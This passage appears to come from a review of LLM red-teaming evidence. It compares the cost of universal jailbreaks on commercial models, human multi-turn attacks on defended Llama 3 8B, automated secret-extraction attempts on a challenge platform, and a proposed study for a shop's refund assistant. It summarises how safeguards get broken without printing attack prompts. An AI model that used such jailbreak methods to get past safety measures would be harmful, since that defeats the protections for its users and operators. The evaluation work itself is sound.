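An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and many of the 63 may be variations on a single idea. Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for a systematic attacker to find and confirm the first one, allowing for near-duplicates. By this second method, the cost is $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain and excluding biology. Grok is cheaper to break by either method, but the order of the domains changes. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain in FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), at $24, but the most expensive of the four by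 the second method, at $206.

Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200, which is 245 times the headline figure for Grok and 51 times the one for Gemini. They report the same $14,200 for every model and domain in which the search failed, although their formula includes the price per attempt, which varies by model. The figure therefore looks more like a common cap than a separate estimate for each model.

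All the costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. The launch post also goes further than the technical report when it says that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok in every domain tested. In the report, neither random search nor the expert's choices produced a universal jailbreak in biology on Grok 4.5.

FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as developers release new models. Results can change quickly between versions. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. Random search, however, found more universal jailbreaks overall on the newer model. FAR.AI gave the companies its full findings before publication, so they may have fixed some of the weaknesses since July.

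### Experienced testers in 2024

An earlier study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), compared automated attacks with attacks by people who could hold a conversation with the target. It used 240 of HarmBench's requests to test four defences, each applied to the small open model Llama 3 8B. Most of the human testers had worked on at least three leading language models before those models were released.

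Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request. If the first tester got only a partial answer, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. The human testers were compared with six automated attacks, each limited to a single turn. The combined rate in the table is the share of requests for which at least one of the six attacks succeeded.

| Defence | Human testers | Best single automated attack | Six automated attacks combined |
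|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The automated results for CYGNET come from its developers' paper and may have used a different system prompt, so the CYGNET row isn't a direct comparison. On the other three defences, the human testers beat the combined attacks by 20 to 65 percentage points.

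The automated attacks were also a poor guide to which defence was better. RR and LAT looked almost equally strong against them, but human testers' success rate was 24 percentage points higher against LAT than against RR.

About 92% of the human successes on HarmBench took more than one turn, which the automated attacks weren't allowed, so the study doesn't show that people are better attackers than programs under equal conditions. But more turns don't always help. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) reports single-turn and multi-turn tests of the same models, and the gap between the two rates ranged from 35 points in one direction for Nova Lite to 55 points in the other for Gemini 3 Pro.

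Other conditions favoured the automated side. Two of the six automated attacks could use the model's internal workings, which the human testers couldn't see. Scoring was also stricter for the human testers, because at least two human reviewers and GPT-4o had to accept each of their successes, while an automated success needed only one human reviewer and GPT-4o. Li and colleagues warn against reading the results as a one-to-one comparison or as proof that human red teaming is superior.

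Human testing was expensive. At 30 minutes per request, the first tester could spend up to 120 hours on a single defence. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence. Li and colleagues say that human testing costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks, so a comparison at equal cost might have had a different result. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) also calls manual red teaming resource-intensive, because it takes skilled people, planning and time.

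Skill in jailbreaking doesn't replace knowledge of the subject. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues tried to remove biosecurity knowledge from a version of Llama 3 8B, then gave the testers the model and 43 biosecurity questions. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and found it difficult to succeed within 30 minutes, so Li and colleagues dropped the limit and stopped the experiment after 240 hours in total. The testers still beat the combined automated attacks by 26 points, but had less success than against any of the HarmBench defences.

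Human testing can also take much longer as defences improve. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* reports that the time UK AI Security Institute testers needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The testers eventually succeeded on every system. This is another reason for caution about the zeros in FAR.AI's results, which came only from attacks fixed in advance.

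### Automated attempts on security challenges

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, reached the opposite conclusion from Li and colleagues. Mulla's team analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a free online platform run by the team's security company, Dreadnode. Crucible had 30 challenges involving language models, and in many of them the user had to get the model to reveal a secret string.

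Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. These rates are the share of pairs of one user and one challenge in which the user eventually succeeded. Only 1.97% of single attempts succeeded.

Only 347 of these pairs involved any automation, and 187 of those also included manual work. The mixed pairs succeeded 63.1% of the time, and the purely automated ones 76.9%. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise the strategy and programs carry it out, but their figures don't show an advantage for mixing the two. The comparison may be unfair to the mixed approach, since a user who solves a challenge with one method has no reason to try the other.

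Automation did better on 25 of the 30 challenges, so the overall gap isn't just because people automated the easy ones. But some of these comparisons involve only one or two users who automated. People also chose whether to automate, and those who can write a program to automate attacks may be better attackers anyway.

The way Mulla and colleagues identified automation may have widened the gap. They had no record of who used a program, so they inferred it from behaviour. Their first rules classed any session with 10 or fewer requests as manual and any with over 1,000 as automated. Somebody who gave up after five attempts would therefore count as a manual failure, and so could a program that stopped that early.

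Successful manual attempts took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues attribute part of this difference to selection, because people are unlikely to write a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in a minute.

### Why the two studies disagree

The number of attempts probably explains much of automation's lead on Crucible, where automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. If every attempt had an independent 1.97% chance of success, 8 attempts would succeed at least once about 15% of the time and 472 almost always. Real attempts aren't independent, and users could return for more sessions, but given those numbers it is surprising that automation led by only 22 points. Li and colleagues limited people by time, while the automated attacks ran with HarmBench's default settings. By Chouldechova and colleagues' standard,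 neither pair of rates can establish which kind of attack is better, because the conditions differed.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives two reasons why human and automated attacks are hard to compare. An automated attack often makes orders of magnitude more attempts, but each one costs far less, so a rate per attempt can be misleading. People also vary widely in skill, particularly in open competitions, where beginners can pull the average down. Crucible was open to anyone, and 41.1% of its users never solved a challenge, whereas Li and colleagues hired experienced professionals. Whether people or programs find more may therefore depend on which people a company can hire.

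The tasks also differed in how easily an attacker could recognise success. The Crucible platform could immediately confirm that a model had revealed the secret string, so a program could keep trying until it worked. HarmBench requests have no such string. GPT-4o, the judge in Li and colleagues' study, often accepted incomplete or irrelevant answers to automated attacks. A program guided by that judge might stop at a useless answer, whereas a person can notice the problem and change course. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) observes that red teaming has no standard definition of success, and argues that automation should therefore complement rather than replace human judgement.

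For the shop's refund assistant, this suggests dividing the work between programs and people according to the outcome being tested. A program can make thousands of attempts to obtain a forbidden refund and check the payment log after each one. A person is better suited to exploring requests for dangerous advice, which leave no such record. FAR.AI's results support a similar division. When an experienced person chose the attacks and software ran them, the success rate was many times higher than with random selection.

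### The comparison that practitioners most need

None of these studies ran a public benchmark or scanner and an application's own probe set on the same deployed application, then counted what each found that the other missed. FAR.AI tested general-purpose services, Li and colleagues tested defences on one small model, and Crucible's challenges were built to be attacked. Brokman and colleagues compared scanners only with each other, and Microsoft's lessons from testing over 100 products include no such count. A security team therefore has little direct evidence for deciding whether to add its own probes to a scan, or whether the scan is worth running.

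The study wouldn't be hard to design. Suppose two teams each spend 40 hours testing a copy of the shop's assistant, one with a scanner and the other with probes it writes from the shop's rules. After people have checked the results, the scanner has found 9 faults and the hand-written probes have found 8, with 3 in common. Of the 14 known faults, 6 were found only by the scanner and 5 only by the hand-written probes, so dropping either method would lose more than a third.

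The researchers would have to count underlying faults rather than successful prompts. FAR.AI's 385 universal jailbreaks on Grok all combine the same 67 techniques, so a developer might stop many of them with one repair. Both teams would need access to the payment log. The researchers should also rate the severity of each fault before they know which team found it. Five faults that let strangers take money matter more than six that produce odd replies. Testing a single shop wouldn't settle the question, because a general chatbot has fewer rules of its own for hand-written probes to test.

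Until somebody runs such a study, the choice between the three approaches depends partly on judgement. The table marks the entries that these studies don't measure.

| | Public benchmarks with fixed prompts | Scanners and automated search | Hand-built probes and human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Plain requests missed the difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol (Timm and colleagues) | Random attacks found the same weak domains as an expert's (Timm and colleagues), but single-turn attacks missed much that people found (Li and colleagues) | People broke more requests over several turns (Li and colleagues), but a written set covers only what its authors think of (judgement) |
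| Repeatability | High if the prompts, settings and judge stay the same (judgement) | High for stored attacks, lower for attacks that adapt to the target (judgement) | Written probes can run again unchanged (judgement), but live results depend on the testers' skill (*The Attacker Moves Second*) |
| Cost | Low, because the prompts already exist (judgement) | $58 to $278 per universal jailbreak on the two weaker models, for someone who has the software (Timm and colleagues) | Up to 30 minutes per tester for each request (Li and colleagues), and up to 7 hours to break a well-defended model (Davies) |
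| Fit to the application | Poor for rules that only one application has (judgement) | Good when a program can recognise success, as with a secret string (Mulla and colleagues); otherwise dependent on set-up (judgement) | Best, because the testers start from the application's own rules and data (judgement) |
| Validation | With HarmBench's instructions, GPT-4o often accepted incomplete or irrelevant answers (Li and colleagues) | FAR.AI's judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks and missed 23.6% of successful ones (Timm and colleagues) | At least two people and GPT-4o approved each HarmBench success (Li and colleagues); a company's own checks may be much weaker (judgement) |
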